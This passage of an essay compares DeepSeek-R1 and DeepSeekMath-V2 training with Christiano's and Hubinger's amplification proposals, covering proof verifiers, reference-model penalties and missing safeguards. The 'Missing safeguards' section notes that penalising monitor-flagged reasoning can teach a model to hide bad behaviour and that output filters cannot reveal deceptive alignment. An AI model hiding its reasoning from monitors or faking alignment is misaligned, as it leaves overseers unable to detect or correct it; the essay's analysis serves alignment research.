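If a proof has a fatal flaw, the model gets a reward of 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and 0 for claiming that the proof is perfect. It gets the full reward of 1 for a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment.

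As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and used repeated meta-verification to check the problems it reported. A proof with enough confirmed problems got the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with none got a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, then trained the verifier on the new labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they reported that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

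Repeated checking helps if the verifier sometimes notices an error. Suppose it has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw on each reading. If the readings were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching the flaw at least once in 64 readings. But extra readings don't help with a flaw that the verifier never recognises.

This is the closest any of these reasoning models comes to approval-based amplification. An overseer with extra computation rates M's answers, M learns to earn high ratings, and training distils the overseer's slow judgements into a faster verifier. From the second round, the verifier also starts from a model trained on both writing and checking proofs, so M's progress can improve its own overseer. The comparison with market making is weaker because, although the verifier predicts experts' scores, nobody trains a second model to change its predictions.

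The competition results suggest that the verifier had no serious problem with rewarding proofs that merely looked convincing, although proofs are where approval should work best. With extensive search, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts checked the proofs.

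DeepSeekMath-V2 shares much of its mechanism with approval-based amplification, but it has a different purpose and does not clearly derive from it. Shao and colleagues wanted more capable mathematical AI, and they based their method on observations about how people check proofs.

### The reference model and the imitation constraint

Hubinger's single-model design gives M a reward from an environment while keeping it close to the answers of Amp(M). R1's training also combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference, but the two references are very different:

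| Training method | Reference | How the reference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's single-model design | The answers of a human helped by M | Improves as M gives the human better help |
| OpenAI's book summaries | A model trained to imitate human summaries | Does not learn from the reward |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An earlier copy of the model itself | Becomes the current model every 400 steps |

R1-Zero's reference model changed about 25 times during training. Each new reference model incorporated everything R1-Zero had learned since the previous change, so the drift that William_S warned about had no overall limit. In Hubinger's design, the human's answers might also drift, but a person would still have to produce them.

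The penalty on R1-Zero was also very weak. If q is the probability of a solution under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model, the penalty is:

0.001 × (q − log q − 1)

If training has made a solution 100 times as likely, q is 0.01 and the penalty is only about 0.004, compared with a weight of 1.73 for a right answer in the earlier example. Although the units differ, training this way is like setting the reward weight λ to 1,000 and the catastrophe weight μ to 0 in Hubinger's joint loss, D − λR + μC.

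Guo and colleagues changed the reference model to balance exploration against stable training. They expected the trained model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and wanted to allow this. Hubinger meant his constraint to keep M close to what a well-informed human would say. The penalty in the book experiment came closer to that aim, because its reference model had learned from human summaries.

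### Missing safeguards

Unrolling imitative amplification gives HCH, a tree of humans, while unrolling R1-Zero's training gives a series of earlier models, ending with one pretrained on web pages and e-books. People are arguably still at the root of that series, because a model that predicts human text partly imitates its writers, but developers did not choose or instruct those writers as they would the humans in HCH. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's developers then encouraged the model to find ways of reasoning that humans don't use.

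Whether R1's training is per-step myopic depends on what counts as a step. If each line of reasoning is a step, the training isn't myopic, because an early line gets credit for a success that comes much later. If the whole response is one step, as in approval-based amplification, then training on a single maths question is myopic, since no reward passes from one question to the next. This restricts planning very little when a response can run to tens of thousands of words. An agent that uses tools for hours before getting a reward has even more room to plan, and training rewards it for planning well.

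R1's training had no catastrophe penalty of the kind Hubinger wanted. The closest equivalent was a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored R1's reasoning as well as its answers, but did not inspect R1's internals or estimate how R1 would behave in situations that hadn't come up in training. Penalising reasoning that a monitor flags can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour.

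DeepSeek relied partly on a filter outside the model. The filter checks users' messages for sensitive words and has DeepSeek-V3 review the conversations it flags. On DeepSeek's own safety test, R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The filter can block harmful answers but can't show whether the model is deceptively aligned.

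### Continuity or resemblance

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional near-future AI scenario, treats current training as an early form of amplification and uses similar notation. Amp(M0) is a model that gets more time to think, or works alongside many copies of itself, with a careful process for selecting the best results. Reinforcement learning then distils those results into a better model, M1. According to *AI 2027*, early versions of this method have worked for years on mathematics and coding, where the amplifier can use known answers. In the story, the method spreads to other work once models can judge less clear-cut results.

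The 2018 paper somewhat supports this view. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable M might take over parts of the human's role, such as choosing sub-questions. They also suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward from the amplified system and training M to maximise it. So neither reinforcement learning nor a shrinking human role is enough to rule out continuity. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best example of continuity, because its developers had to build a better overseer once they could no longer rely on an answer key.

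The case that R1's reasoning training merely resembles amplification starts with their shared loop, which came from expert iteration. Amplification added a way to run that loop on human judgement when there was no external objective. R1's reasoning training uses an external objective and doesn't include that addition. R1's developers credited AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration for their failed tree search, which suggests a common ancestor rather than descent from amplification. The limits also differ, since amplification's is HCH, a tree of humans, while the limit of R1's training is whatever reasoning produces the most correct answers.

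The argument that R1 resembles the 2020 proposals is stronger, because its method works best on the questions that didn't need amplification. DeepSeekMath-V2's mechanism is arguably closer to amplification's, but it still lacks the safeguards that made amplification an alignment proposal.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano hoped researchers could build a solution to alignment into AlphaGo Zero's training loop. If powerful AI turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero, that might get them "much of the way to an aligned AI". One commenter thought making the distillation step safe would be the hardest part. Reasoning models now resemble AlphaGo Zero in some ways, but R1's developers used the loop without solving that problem.
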